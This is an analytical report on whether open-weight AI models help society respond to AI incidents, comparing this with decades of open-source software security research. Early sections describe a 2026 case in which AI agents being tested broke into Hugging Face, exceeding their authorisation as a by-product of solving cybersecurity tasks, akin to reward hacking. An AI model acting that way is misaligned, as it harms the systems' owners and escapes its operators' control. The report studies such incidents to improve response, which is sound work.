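# Do openly available AI models help society respond to AI incidents?

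## What counts as openness, an AI incident and a response

Anyone can download, run and modify the trained parameters of an open-weight AI model. Supporters argue that such models help society respond when AI systems cause harm, and say openness did the same for software. The question became practical in July 2026, when AI agents being tested at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the safety filters of commercial models blocked the company's investigators, who then analysed the attack with an open-weight model on their own infrastructure.

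### Open source software, open-weight models and hosted models

Open source software comes with source code that anyone may read, change and redistribute. Standard licences such as MIT, Apache and GPL grant those rights. A programmer who finds a flaw can often trace it to particular lines, rewrite them, rebuild the program and share the corrected version.

*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) lists the components of an advanced model as its training data, its code and its weights, which are the numerical parameters the model learned in training. An open-weight release makes the weights public and often little else. For example, Meta's Llama models come with the code that runs them but not the code that trained them, and their licences restrict their use, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

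Someone who downloads such a model can run it as often as they like, observe its internal calculations and train it further on new examples (fine-tuning). They cannot rebuild it from scratch or look up which training examples produced a given behaviour, because developers usually do not release the training data and code. The download also leaves out the filters on requests and answers, the monitoring of users and the records of past sessions that the developer's own service adds. It does not normally include the harness, the software that turns a model into an agent by giving it tools, memory and instructions.

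A hosted model runs on its provider's servers, and users reach it through an interface that the provider controls. Both hosted and open-weight models vary in how much access they give. Some providers let customers fine-tune a hosted model without seeing its weights, and a few developers publish weights, data and code together, which comes much closer to open source in the software sense. For incident response, the largest difference is how much control the developer keeps after release. The provider of a hosted model can refuse a request, close an account or change the model for every user at once. The developer of an open-weight model can do none of this to a copy that someone already has. Hosting sites can take the files down, which stops casual users, but Bengio and colleagues point out that motivated users can still find copies elsewhere.

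### What counts as an AI incident

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) held a workshop on AI incidents on 14 May 2026, where several speakers presented definitions. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) proposed two categories. In an AI cybersecurity incident, someone attacks an AI system by stealing the model, poisoning its training data or hiding instructions in text it will read. In an AI-induced incident, "the development, use, or malfunction of an AI system caused harm".

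That second category is very broad and covers both a criminal who gets a model's help with a bioweapon and a model that invents facts. McGregor (2026), who directs a public catalogue called the AI Incident Database, divided it by intent in *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*. He counts intended harms as misuse and unintended ones as accidents or malfunctions, with attacks on AI systems as a separate class. A third definition came from In-Q-Tel, an investment organisation that works with the US government. Its *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026) included behaviour that causes "immediate or potential harm to people or property".

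Whether a definition includes "potential" harm determines whether it covers near misses. If an agent tries to use a stolen password and a filter stops it, nobody has suffered harm, so the event falls outside the NIST wording for AI-induced incidents. It still calls for a response, which will probably take less effort than responding to the next attempt. It is therefore more useful to define an AI incident broadly, as an event in which an AI system's use or behaviour causes harm or comes close to it.

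Within that definition, human misuse and misbehaving agents need separate treatment. In misuse, a person intends harm and uses a model to help cause it. A misbehaving agent is an AI system that uses tools to take harmful actions its operator did not authorise. The closest entry in the NIST list of malfunctions is reward hacking, in which a system scores well on a task in a way its designers did not intend. OpenAI's technical report on the July intrusion describes something similar, in which the models' unintended actions were a by-product of their attempts to solve a set of cybersecurity tests. Responders to misuse try to identify the person responsible and block their access. When an agent misbehaves, its operator is usually willing to help, and the fix is to change the model, the harness or the permissions.

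Responders may not know at first which of the two they face. On 16 July, Hugging Face could not identify the model behind the attack. It wrote that an "attacker" had used either a jailbroken hosted model (one prompted to bypass its safeguards) or an unrestricted open-weight model. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) publicly acknowledged its part in the attack.

Incident counts also need careful interpretation. In-Q-Tel's 2021 analysis of 169 publicly reported AI incidents found no attacker in 95% of them, but those incidents date from 1988 to 2021, before today's agents existed. McGregor adds that misuse of a hosted model is also a security incident if the model was not supposed to serve the request. Someone who runs an open-weight model at home doesn't breach a provider's filter, so the same harm can be classified differently depending on how the developer released the model.

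### The phases of response

Incident response, in the broad sense, means preparing for, detecting, analysing, containing, recovering from and reporting an incident. NIST's older guidance for computer security described a cycle of four phases: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and post-incident activity. NIST's *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025) replaced the cycle with six functions. Govern, Identify and Protect cover preparation, while Detect, Respond and Recover cover the incident. Organisations feed back lessons from all six functions as soon as they learn them. NIST made the change because the old cycle suited rare, narrow incidents that a separate team could handle in a day or two, whereas recovery now often takes weeks or months.

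The Frontier Model Forum (FMF), a non-profit that AI companies support, defines response more narrowly. FMF's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) says response starts when someone identifies an incident. It distinguishes response from reporting (a formal notice to an authority) and from information sharing (a continuing exchange among developers, researchers and governments). It also warns against treating a duty to report as a substitute for the ability to respond.

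Most of this carries over to AI, according to two practitioners whose abstracts appear in NIST's workshop programme, *Speakers, Presenters, Panelists*. Robert Saul of Amazon Web Services describes the same cycle applied to new assets. Before an incident, an organisation has to list its models, training data and agents' tools, and start logging prompts. During one, it may have to choose between stopping an agent mid-task and rolling the model back to an earlier version while other systems still depend on it. Kyriakos Lambros of the security company Zenity argues that containment has to focus more on what an agent is authorised to do than on where it sits in the network. Lambros also says that forensic work on agents fails unless someone has already recorded the conditions needed to reproduce what the agent did.

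Brennen adds that finding the cause of an AI failure can take weeks, and recommends that every system have a short-term containment plan before deployment. Responders will therefore often have to contain a failure before they finish analyzing it.

### The exposure window

The exposure window is the time from the start of an attack, or the discovery of a flaw, until the affected systems are safe. The security writer Bruce Schneier coined the phrase "window of exposure" for software flaws, as an essay that the mailing list Information Security News carried recalls. For comparing open and closed models it helps to write the window as a sum:

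exposure window = time to detect + time to analyse + time to contain + time to repair + time to adopt the repair

| Term | With a software flaw | With a misbehaving agent |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Someone notices the flaw or its exploitation | Someone notices that an agent is exceeding its authority |
| Analyse | Find the faulty code and the systems it affects | Reconstruct what the agent did, and why |
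| Contain | Block the attack or disconnect the system | Stop the agent and revoke its credentials |
| Repair | Write and test a patch | Change the model, the harness or the permissions |
| Adopt | Install the patch wherever the flaw exists | Update or replace every copy in use |

The sum is a simplification. The steps overlap, and overlapping hours should count once. The damage also varies from day to day within the window. *Windows of Vulnerability* (2000) models intrusions as rising from the discovery of a flaw until a patch or workaround appears. Good containment reduces the damage on the remaining days without closing the window.

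These terms are hard to measure even for software, which has decades of records. In *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026) looked for dated evidence on 3,758 flaws that attackers had exploited. They found the date of a fix for 15.7% of the flaws, but found no dates for when vendors learned of them. Each organisation installs a fix on its own date, which is not public.

Where figures exist, the longest stage can be the first or the last. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy cite a study by Bilge and Dumitraş of 18 flaws that attackers had used for an average of 312 days before public disclosure. Shehada and Qian (2026), in *Aftershock*, traced security fixes from the public Linux code to Google's Pixel phones and found a median delay of 181 days, based on eight pairs of flaw and device. Both samples are too small to give a typical value, but they show that a quick repair may achieve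 little on its own. In an invented example, detection takes 30 days, analysis two, containment one, repair seven and adoption 180. Halving the repair time would shorten this 220-day window by less than 2%.

Anyone who claims that openness "speeds defence" has to specify which part of the response it shortens, and may have to acknowledge that another part takes longer. For example, a provider can roll out a repair to all users of a hosted model, but the developer of an open-weight model cannot guarantee that anyone will adopt an update.

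### Five ways openness might help

The most familiar mechanism is outside inspection, in which people who do not work for the developer look for flaws and causes. This could make detection and analysis faster. Bengio and colleagues think that open weights make harmful flaws more likely to be discovered, though they do not say discovery is certain.

If outsiders can also change what they inspect, they can attempt a repair without waiting for the developer, by patching a program's source code or further training an open-weight model. This shortens the time to repair, but it shortens the time to adoption only if other users trust a stranger's version enough to install it.

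A third mechanism is that responders can work without a vendor's permission. A hosted model or its filters may decline a defender's legitimate request, because attack code looks much the same whoever submits it. This is called provider refusal, and it can halt an urgent analysis. When responders run a model on their own machines, no provider can refuse their requests, although the developer may have trained the model to decline some.

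Private local use, the fourth, keeps evidence on the responder's own systems. Attack logs can contain passwords and customers' data, and Hugging Face counted it as a benefit that none of this left its systems. Local use is less certain to save time, because it does so only where law, contract or caution would have delayed sending the material to somebody else.

The last item is shared tools and knowledge, meaning the detectors, test suites and written accounts that one team publishes and another reuses. These could shorten any of the five terms. They depend least on open weights, since developers can share them while keeping their models closed. The FMF, for example, runs a channel for its members to exchange information on threats and vulnerabilities.

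### The responder's tool and the model under investigation

In an incident, an open-weight model can be the tool that responders use or the subject of their investigation. *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (Nelson, 2026) lists other roles for AI: victim, deceiver and force-multiplier, the last two for either attacker or defender. The distinction between tool and subject matters most to the case for openness, because different mechanisms apply to each.

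Responders who need a tool want a capable model that won't refuse the material and that they can use privately. Being able to run the model locally and without anyone's permission matters most to them, and whether anyone can explain its inner workings hardly matters. When the model is itself under investigation, outsiders' ability to inspect and repair it independently matters more. Open weights let an outsider rerun the same model, but much of the evidence is in the harness, the instructions and the logs, which the operator holds whether or not the weights are public.

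In the July 2026 case, responders used the open-weight model only as a tool. The models that had misbehaved belonged to OpenAI, including an internal research model it had never released. The case can therefore support a claim about open models as tools for responders, but it doesn't show whether open weights make a misbehaving model easier to understand or repair.

### The argument in four premises

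Set out in full, the case for openness runs as follows.

1. Openness sped up defence in software.
2. It did so through the five mechanisms above.
3. Those mechanisms carry over to AI incidents.
4. The gain to responders exceeds what attackers gain from the same openness and what society loses in central control.

The first two premises concern the history of software, so studies of software can test them. The first could hold even if the second fails. For example, open source projects might repair flaws quickly because large companies pay their maintainers, and publishing a model's weights would not reproduce that effect. Direct evidence from AI incidents could support the third premise even if the software record proved disappointing.

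Premise four is the hardest to settle because it requires weighing different kinds of things against each other. Anyone who can download a model can also remove its safeguards, and once the weights are public, the developer can no longer monitor for abuse, suspend users or withdraw the model. Bengio and colleagues describe one way to weigh these drawbacks, which is to consider marginal risk, the risk that a release adds beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. They caution that small increases in risk, each acceptable by itself, can add up over successive releases.

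An open-weight model helps responders only to the extent that it is better than the best closed alternative they could have used. Hugging Face compared its open-weight model with commercial models behind their ordinary filters, and said that its experience was not an argument against such safeguards. Vetted access, in which a provider gives checked users a closed model with fewer refusals, would be a stronger alternative. When a closed model is itself under investigation, its developer can also invite outsiders to examine it. OpenAI said on 29 July that it was working with two AI research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, on an outside assessment of how its models had behaved.

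The best alternative also depends on who is responding. A large company may have a provider's security team on call and a contract that covers sensitive data. A small firm attacked over a weekend may have only the public version of a hosted model, with its filters, and may also lack the hardware to run a capable open-weight model.

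## Why opening software could help defenders, attackers or neither

### What Kerckhoffs and Raymond claimed

The argument for openness in security predates software. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a secure military system must not depend on keeping its design secret, so that it "can be stolen by the enemy without causing trouble" (translation quoted in Hoepman and Jacobs, 2007, *Increased Security Through Open Source*). Only the key, which users can change, has to stay secret.

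Kerckhoffs told designers to assume that the enemy knows how their system works. He did not claim that publishing a system improves it, and a designer can follow his principle without publishing anything. Hoepman and Jacobs add that a system's design and its implementation hardly differed in his day. A modern program can follow a sound design and still contain many coding errors, so the principle does not settle whether to publish the code as well.

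Eric Raymond wrote that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow" in *Release Early, Release Often*, a chapter of *The Cathedral and the Bazaar*. He named this Linus's Law after Linus Torvalds, who started Linux. He also put it more carefully, writing that if a program has enough testers and co-developers, someone will quickly characterise almost every problem, and the fix will be obvious to someone.

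This leaves open whether publishing code attracts enough people, and whether anyone will install the fix. It is also a claim about bugs in general. Ordinary bugs often cause visible failures in normal use, but people usually have to look for security flaws, as the security researcher Eric Rescorla notes in *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004), and attackers are among those looking.

### Anderson's equivalence result

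In *Security in Open versus Closed Systems*, the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson (2002) used reliability growth theory to work out whether defenders or attackers gain more if openness makes flaws easier for everyone to find. Engineers use this theory to predict how often a program will fail as testers remove its bugs.

Suppose a program contains many flaws, and random testing hits flaw *i* at an average rate of Eᵢ per hour. The chance that this flaw is still undetected after t hours is e^(−Eᵢt). To get the rate at which further testing turns up flaws, multiply each flaw's own rate by its chance of having survived, and add up the results:

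rate after t hours = Σ Eᵢ e^(−Eᵢt) ≈ K/t

Each term in the sum shrinks exponentially, but the total shrinks much more slowly, because testers remove the common flaws first and leave a long tail of rare ones. For large programs, the total is approximately K/t over a wide range of t, where K is a constant that is lower when the initial code is better.

Now suppose that opening the source makes everyone search λ times faster. In t hours, defenders do what used to take λt hours, so an attacker searching at the old speed would find flaws at a rate of only K/(λt). But the attacker also searches λ times faster, so the actual rate is λ × K/(λt) = K/t, the same as before.

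For example, let K be 100 and suppose defenders have tested for 10,000 hours. With the source closed, an attacker finds flaws at a rate of 100/10,000, or 0.01 per hour, which is one every 100 hours. If openness makes searching five times faster, the defenders' testing is equivalent to 50,000 hours with the source closed, and an attacker searching at the old speed would find only 0.002 flaws per hour. But the attacker also searches five times faster, so the rate returns to 0.01.

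Openness need not speed up both sides equally. If it speeds up defenders by a factor d and attackers by a factor a, the attacker's rate becomes (a/d) × K/t, so openness helps the side with the larger factor.

| Defenders' speed-up | Attacker's speed-up | Flaws the attacker finds per hour | Average wait for a flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (closed source) | None | 0.01 | 100 hours |
| 5 | 5 | 0.01 | 100 hours |
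| 5 | 2 | 0.004 | 250 hours |
| 2 | 5 | 0.025 | 40 hours |
| None (nobody reviews) | 5 | 0.05 | 20 hours |

Extra reviewers also increase the defenders' factor, d. Doubling the number of people searching increases d as much as doubling their speed.

The two effects cancel out only if defenders fix the flaws they find. Anderson stated this assumption in the appendix of his 2002 paper. In a later version, *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, he listed it with the others: flaws are numerous and independent, testers find them at random, and someone fixes them at once.

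In the example, opening the source is no longer neutral if defenders leave some of the flaws they find unfixed. Suppose that attackers would have found one flaw per hour before any testing, and that defenders never fix 1% of the flaws they find. With closed source, attackers then find about 0.02 flaws per hour. If opening the source lets both sides search five times faster, attackers find about 0.06 per hour, three times as many, because the unfixed flaws stay in place while attackers search faster.

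Anderson thought openness could still make a difference in practice when something breaks the symmetry, and he gave examples on both sides. Programmers who expect strangers to read their code may write it more carefully, which lowers K. But when a researcher publishes a new type of attack, an attacker can browse the Linux source to see whether it applies, while testing it on Windows takes more work. Vendors can also be slow to fix bugs. One study found that IBM fixed bugs in its mainframe operating systems the eighth time customers reported them.

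Attackers have the advantage when software has many flaws that are each hard to find, whether its source is open or closed. Anderson imagines a program with a million flaws, each of which takes a billion hours to find on average. An attacker needs only one flaw and will find one in about 1,000 hours. A defender who searches for a million hours has only about a one in 1,000 chance of having found that same flaw.

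### Swire's model of when disclosure helps

Anderson's model concerns how fast people find flaws. The law professor Peter Swire asked more broadly when revealing information about a defence makes it stronger. Computer security experts say "there is no security through obscurity", while soldiers learn that "loose lips sink ships". In a 2004 article, Swire reconciles these views by scoring each disclosure on how much it helps attackers and how much it helps defenders, according to the summary in Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*.

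| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain | Open source |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military | Information sharing |

Disclosure is clearly right in the open source case and clearly wrong in the military case. Republishing information that is already in the public domain changes little. In the information sharing case, both attackers and defenders stand to gain, so it makes sense to tell only selected defenders, if possible.

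Swire's 2001 draft, *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, uses a hidden pit to explain why secrecy often protects computers less well than military bases. A trespasser walks towards a house along a path where the owner has dug a pit and covered it with leaves. The pit works well the first time, but afterwards the trespasser, or friends who hear about the fall, will walk around it. Secrecy loses its value when attackers can try repeatedly, learn from each attempt and share what they learn. They can do this to firewalls, mass-market software and encryption, usually with little effort. But an attacker can pass a hidden camera many times without learning that it exists, so Swire thinks surveillance should often stay secret.

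The model rates its factors only as high or low, which led the security writer Adam Shostack to call it "semi-mathematical" in *Swire on Disclosure* (2004). Swire also suggested that open source advocates implicitly assume outsiders already know everything relevant about a flaw, much as share prices in a perfectly efficient market reflect all information. Shostack disagreed with the comparison, arguing that information about flaws moves through separate public, restricted and underground markets. If so, most attackers may not know about a flaw that a few have found, and publishing it would still help those who don't.

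There is evidence that disclosure helps attackers. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compared attacks on flaws disclosed in full with attacks on flaws that went through limited disclosure. Full disclosure made attacks spread faster and reach more targets, and raised the risk of a first attack after the report. The study concerns announcements of particular flaws, which help attackers more directly than source code does. But it contradicts one of the three assumptions Swire listed behind the open source view, that disclosure gives attackers nothing. The other two are that disclosure improves the design of defences and spreads good defences to other people.

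Swire concluded that disclosure helps most when a system has many independent users, when nobody can reach the friendly users without also reaching attackers, and when nobody can order the friendly users to improve their defences. The developers of a popular web server, for example, can't identify its users or give them orders the way an army can with its soldiers.

### Hoepman and Jacobs's case for opening the source

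Hoepman and Jacobs accept that opening the source helps attackers at first, but they still favour it. They explain why by separating three things that people often call security. Security itself is the number and severity of a system's flaws, exposure is the likelihood of a successful attack, and risk combines that likelihood with the damage the attack would do. Publishing the source of an existing program adds no flaws, so its security does not change at first, but its exposure probably rises.

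Hoepman and Jacobs expect both to improve later, because outsiders can inspect and repair the program and developers take more care when sloppy code would embarrass them. They also cite evidence that open source patches arrive almost twice as fast.

Their argument also relies on the claim that closed source gives little protection. Source code can leak, as it did from the voting machine maker Diebold and from Microsoft, and attackers can find flaws in a compiled program with debuggers and disassemblers. Users cannot repair a program without its source, so if the vendor has shut down or dropped the product, nobody will fix it. Keeping the source closed therefore hurts defenders more than attackers, which in Anderson's terms means that openness gives defenders the larger factor.

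The article sets out several objections. Defenders must patch every flaw because an attacker needs only one, and publishing code does not guarantee that anyone qualified will read it. Contributors can also be malicious. In November 2003, Linux developers found a back door disguised as an error check. Hoepman and Jacobs answer that poor quality control is a fault of particular projects, which would be just as insecure if their source were closed. This is fair, but it means their case applies only to well-run projects. They also limit it to general-purpose computers, because owners often cannot patch embedded systems, such as the software inside appliances.

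### Does finding flaws reduce their supply?

So far everyone has assumed that finding and fixing flaws leaves attackers with fewer to find. Rescorla tested this and found little support for it. He began with a researcher who has discovered a flaw that nobody else knows about. Publishing it along with a fix leads to attacks on people who haven't installed the fix, at a cost he calls C_pub. If the researcher keeps quiet, there is no cost unless an attacker rediscovers the flaw, with probability p. The attacker would then exploit it secretly for a while, at a cost of C_priv, before it became public anyway. Publishing reduces the expected cost only if

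p × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub

If the secret attacks would do a tenth as much damage as the public ones, p has to exceed 91%. Rescorla thought p was far lower, because a program may contain so many flaws that two people rarely find the same one.

To estimate p, he looked for signs that flaws were running out in four operating system releases, two open source and two closed, using ICAT, a NIST index of known flaws. None showed a clear decline in discoveries over time. He then grouped flaws by the year they entered the code, from 1997 to 2000, and only the 1999 group showed a clear decline. Under the estimate most favourable to flaw-finding, flaws had a half-life of roughly three years. Even then, he argued, delay has value, since most people would rather face an attack later than now. Depending on how heavily they discount the future, discovery by attackers would have to do 12% to 52% more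 damage than discovery by researchers before publishing was worthwhile.

Rescorla also noted a disadvantage specific to open source. An open source project generally cannot fix a flaw without revealing it, because anyone can read the change, whereas a vendor of closed software may be able to hide the fix in a routine update.

Two replies in the mailing-list thread *Is finding security holes a good idea?* challenged Rescorla's accounting. One argued that the real benefit comes when the security community learns from its mistakes and finds lasting solutions to whole classes of problem. Rescorla partly concedes this, since his paper exempts research into new classes of flaw. The other reply warned that a self-spreading program (a worm) could exploit an unknown flaw on a huge scale before anyone had a fix or workaround. C_priv could then be much larger than he assumed.

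Andy Ozment challenged the data in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (2005), where he checked whom Microsoft had credited in its security bulletins from 2002 to 2004. Of 182 flaws with a credited finder, at least two people had independently reported 14, or 7.7%. This is probably an underestimate, because it covers only the months when Microsoft was preparing each patch. The 7.7% is far below 91%, but it measures rediscovery by helpful researchers over a short period, while Rescorla's p concerns attackers over a program's lifetime.

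Ozment also traced 39 flaws in OpenBSD, an open source operating system, and found signs that fewer remained to be discovered. He could not measure how many people were searching, so waning interest might have explained the decline in discoveries. In a larger study, *Milk or Wine* (2006), Ozment and Schechter followed OpenBSD for seven and a half years and again found that reports of flaws in its old code declined, though more slowly. In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues (2022) extended the record to 22 years, added nine years of the Firefox browser, and found that both programs became less vulnerable.

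These results weaken Rescorla's claim for old code, but they may not extend to new code. Shi and colleagues found that today's developers do not necessarily write more secure code than earlier ones. In *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?*, Dana quotes a study of open source projects that found no evidence that developers were introducing significantly fewer flaws over time. Reviewers can reduce the flaws in code that doesn't change, but a project that keeps adding features may add flaws as fast as reviewers remove them.

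### Conditions that favour defenders

Openness favours defenders only if the published material is readable enough to repair as well as to attack. Attackers can search compiled programs for flaws, but Anderson notes that these programs may be difficult to patch. Publishing the source therefore lets defenders make repairs they could not make before, while it only speeds up the search for flaws that attackers could already do.

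Many motivated people also have to read the code. The benefit depends on how much scrutiny each component actually gets, and Anderson doubts that volunteers will give the dull parts of Linux, such as the drivers for smartcard readers, as much attention as a hostile government might. Having different kinds of testers helps, as well as having many of them, because one tester can work on a program until it seems reliable and a second can then quickly find several bugs.

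A reviewer who finds a flaw needs someone to check the fix, accept it and distribute it. Vendors do not always do this. Anderson's team once gave a vendor nine months' notice before publishing a flaw, and the vendor spent all nine months arguing about which department was to blame. With open source software, users can bypass such a vendor if they have a maintainer they trust.

Finally, users have to install the fix. This condition affects Rescorla's calculation most, because quick installation shrinks C_pub. If public attacks do only a tenth as much damage as secret ones, publishing does more good than harm once the chance of rediscovery exceeds 9%, instead of 91%. When users don't install fixes, attackers learn from the publication about a flaw that is still there. O'Reilly's *Open Source and Security* includes a complaint from a developer who had agonised over when to release a security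 advisory. Many users ignored it, and a worm soon spread through their unpatched machines.

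## What studies of software found about the speed of repair

Since the early 2000s, researchers have compared how long open and closed source developers take to fix security flaws. Open source developers are usually somewhat faster, but repair is only one of the five parts of the exposure window. Records of when flaws entered the code, when fixes became public and when users installed them show much longer delays in other parts.

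### Direct comparisons of open and closed source

In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues found that open source vendors released patches faster than closed source vendors, which is the clearest result in favour of open source. They modelled how long vendors took to release a patch, using records from SecurityFocus, a security website, and CERT, a centre that coordinates responses to reported flaws. Vendors in general responded faster to severe flaws, and public disclosure raised the probability of a patch at any given moment nearly two and a half times.

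The instantaneous probability is the chance that a vendor who has not yet released a patch will do so in the next moment. If a vendor has a constant 1% chance of releasing a patch each day, the average wait is 100 days. Multiplying that chance by 2.5 cuts the average wait to 40 days.

The Shape of Code blog post *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016) reanalyses the data, which cover 2001 to 2003. After adjusting for severity, vendor size and year, its model puts an open source vendor's chance of releasing a patch at any moment about 24% higher than other vendors'. In the example above, that would cut the wait from 100 days to about 81. However, the model fits poorly, explaining only about 15% of the variation. The post also concludes that private disclosure delays patches by 35% on average. That looks like a misreading, because a positive coefficient in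 this type of model means a faster patch, so the post is not a reliable guide to the effect of disclosure.

If the other two estimates are roughly right, publicising a flaw sped up its repair much more than publishing the source code did. Outsiders can also put pressure on closed source vendors by publicising flaws in their software.

Sridhar, Altinkemer and Rees (2005), in *Software Vulnerabilities*, found a smaller difference. They studied operating systems, including Linux, Windows and Apple's, and counted the days from when a vendor learned of a flaw to its public advisory or patch. Where they knew both dates, the average was 33.8 days for 228 open source flaws and 42.4 days for 224 proprietary ones. Adding another 170 flaws, whose missing discovery dates they estimated, narrowed the gap to 34.3 days against 38.9, which was borderline significant even by a lenient standard (p = 0.10).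 Open source was quicker in 2001, 2002 and 2003, while proprietary vendors were quicker in 2000 and 2004, though very few flaws from those two years had known dates.

*Is Open Source Security a Myth?* (Schryen, 2011) compared eight open source packages with nine closed ones that did similar jobs, such as Firefox with Internet Explorer and MySQL with Oracle's database. In the median open source package, 17.6% of published flaws had no patch, compared with 30.4% in the median closed one. Highly severe flaws made up 30% of the total in the median open package and 46% in the median closed one, but this difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.06). Schryen concluded that the two groups did not differ significantly and that a vendor's policy mattered more than whether its source code was open, though he wrote that open source development seemed to prevent "extremely bad" patching.

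### Why the results differ

Schryen checked only whether each flaw had a patch by the end of February 2009, not how quickly vendors patched it, because he thought the publication dates in the US government's database of flaws were too unreliable. A vendor that patched everything slowly would still have scored well. His result is therefore compatible with Arora and colleagues' finding of a faster open source response.

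The samples also differ in size. A statistical test on only 17 packages can easily miss a real difference. Sridhar and colleagues studied hundreds of flaws, but repair times varied so widely (with standard deviations above 50 days) that an average gap of nine days is hard to distinguish from chance.

Severity also affects the comparison, because vendors fix severe flaws faster. In the larger of the two datasets that Sridhar and colleagues used, 54% of the proprietary flaws were highly severe, compared with 49% of the open source ones. This should have slightly lowered the average repair time for proprietary software, so comparing flaws of equal severity might have shown a slightly larger open source lead.

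The effect of vendor policy is clearest within a single company. Schryen found that Microsoft had left 4% of published flaws unpatched in Office 2003, but a third in its two operating systems and two thirds in its browser and email program. All of these products were closed source.

Schoen (2022) analysed more recent data from Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software and normally gives the vendor 90 days to fix each one before publishing it. The analysis covered flaws that the team reported from 2019 to 2021 and that vendors had since fixed.

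| Vendor | Flaws fixed | Average days to fix | Fixed within 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linux | 25 | 25 | 96% |
| Google | 56 | 44 | 95% |
| Mozilla | 10 | 46 | 90% |
| Adobe | 19 | 65 | 79% |
| Apple | 84 | 69 | 87% |
| Samsung | 10 | 72 | 80% |
| Microsoft | 80 | 83 | 76% |
| Oracle | 7 | 109 | 43% |

Linux and Mozilla, which develop open source software, are among the three vendors that fixed the flaws reported by Project Zero fastest. But several of the samples are small, and Project Zero's researchers chose what to examine. Vendors may also treat these reports as unusually urgent because they know the team will publish. The average repair time for all vendors fell from 67 days in 2019 to 52 in 2021. Schoen suspects it fell because deadlines had become standard practice and vendors had learned from each other.

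Browsers allow a closer comparison because their public code shows when developers wrote a fix as well as when they released it. Chrome's developers took an average of 5 days to publish a fix in the code and another 25 to ship it to users. Firefox's averages were 17 and 21 days. WebKit, the open source engine behind Apple's Safari, had a public fix after an average of 12 days, but Apple took another 61 to ship it. The total of 73 days is longer than the 61-day average across all of Project Zero's vendors.

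In Schoen's data, Apple took an average of 70 days to fix flaws in iOS, while Samsung and Google each took 72 to fix flaws in their versions of Android, which is built on open source code. Google's average is based on only six flaws.

### How long flaws last and when attackers learn of them

Repair times are measured from when someone reports a flaw, so they leave out the years in which nobody noticed it. To estimate that period, Li and Paxson collected 4,080 fixes for 3,094 flaws in 682 open source projects for *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Security Patches*. For each fix, they looked up when developers had last changed the lines it replaced. The flaw is usually at least as old as that change, so the method gives a minimum age.

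A third of the flaws Li and Paxson studied had been in the code for more than three years. In half of the projects, the median age of a flaw was above 438 days, and one flaw in Kerberos, a login system, had been there for over 21 years. Severe flaws did not stay in the code for a noticeably shorter time than minor ones. The type of flaw mattered more. The median was 230 days for a common flaw in database queries and 781 days for buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of its allotted memory. The results show that public code can contain a serious flaw for years without anyone reporting it, but they cannot show that openness made detection slower, because the study had no closed source projects to compare.

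Li and Paxson estimated that about 7% of fixes were incomplete and 5% introduced new errors. In the cases they checked by hand, developers typically took half a year to finish an incomplete fix.

Once developers find a flaw, they usually commit a fix (add it to the project's code) by the time the flaw is publicly disclosed, as they did for 78.8% of the flaws studied. But a public fix reveals the flaw, as Rescorla noted, and developers committed over half of the fixes more than a week before disclosure. During that time, most users had no update to install and did not know they needed one.

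Fixes still often become public before flaws are officially disclosed. In *An empirical study on vulnerability disclosure management of open source software systems*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues examined 21,501 flaws that projects on the code-hosting site GitHub disclosed from 2017 to 2023. For 78% of them, a fix was public before the official disclosure, by a median of 38 days. In about a third of these cases, developers added the fix directly to the main version of the code with a message that mentioned security. Users had also publicly discussed 42% of all the flaws before disclosure, often in projects that gave no instructions for reporting a flaw privately.

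Attackers can still find some security fixes when the messages describing code changes are vague. In an experiment on Firefox 3, researchers trained a program to rank new code changes by how likely they were to be security fixes, even without the links to bug reports. An attacker who used the ranking and read at most two changes a day could have gained five extra months with exploitable flaws over an eight-month period. According to Schoen, Mozilla now delays adding security fixes to Firefox's public code, giving up some openness to protect users.

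Some evidence suggests that attackers move faster against open source software. Sam Ransbotham of Boston College studied two years of intrusion detection logs, with 400 million alerts from 960 clients of a security company. LinuxInsider's *FOSS* reports that attempts to exploit open source flaws began about three days sooner than attempts on proprietary ones, and that their overall penetration was roughly 50% higher.

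Aitel (2010), in *Open Source Not Exploited More Often*, objected that a single widely attacked flaw in WordPress, a popular publishing system, could change the overall result. He added that Microsoft releases patches in monthly batches, so attackers need to write an exploit for only one flaw in each batch, whereas open source projects release fixes one at a time. Intrusion detection systems also tend to miss attacks on unpublished flaws. These objections cast more doubt on the 50% figure than on the idea that public code saves attackers some time. A three-day head start for attackers is smaller than the five to nine days that open source developers gain in Sridhar and colleagues' comparison, but it would offset a good part of that gain.

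### Heartbleed, Log4Shell and the xz backdoor

Three well-known emergencies in open source software allow a comparison of whole exposure windows.

| | Heartbleed | Log4Shell | xz backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | OpenSSL, which encrypts web traffic | Log4j, which keeps logs for Java programs | XZ Utils, which compresses files |
| Time in released versions before disclosure | About two years | About eight years | About five weeks |
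| Who found it | Google and the Finnish company Codenomicon, separately | A researcher at Alibaba Cloud | A Microsoft engineer |
| First fix | Six days after Google's report | 16 days after the report, but incomplete | Linux distributions soon went back to older versions |
| Installation | About 3% of popular encrypted sites still vulnerable after almost two months | Thousands of packages had to update twice | Few systems in everyday use had the bad version |

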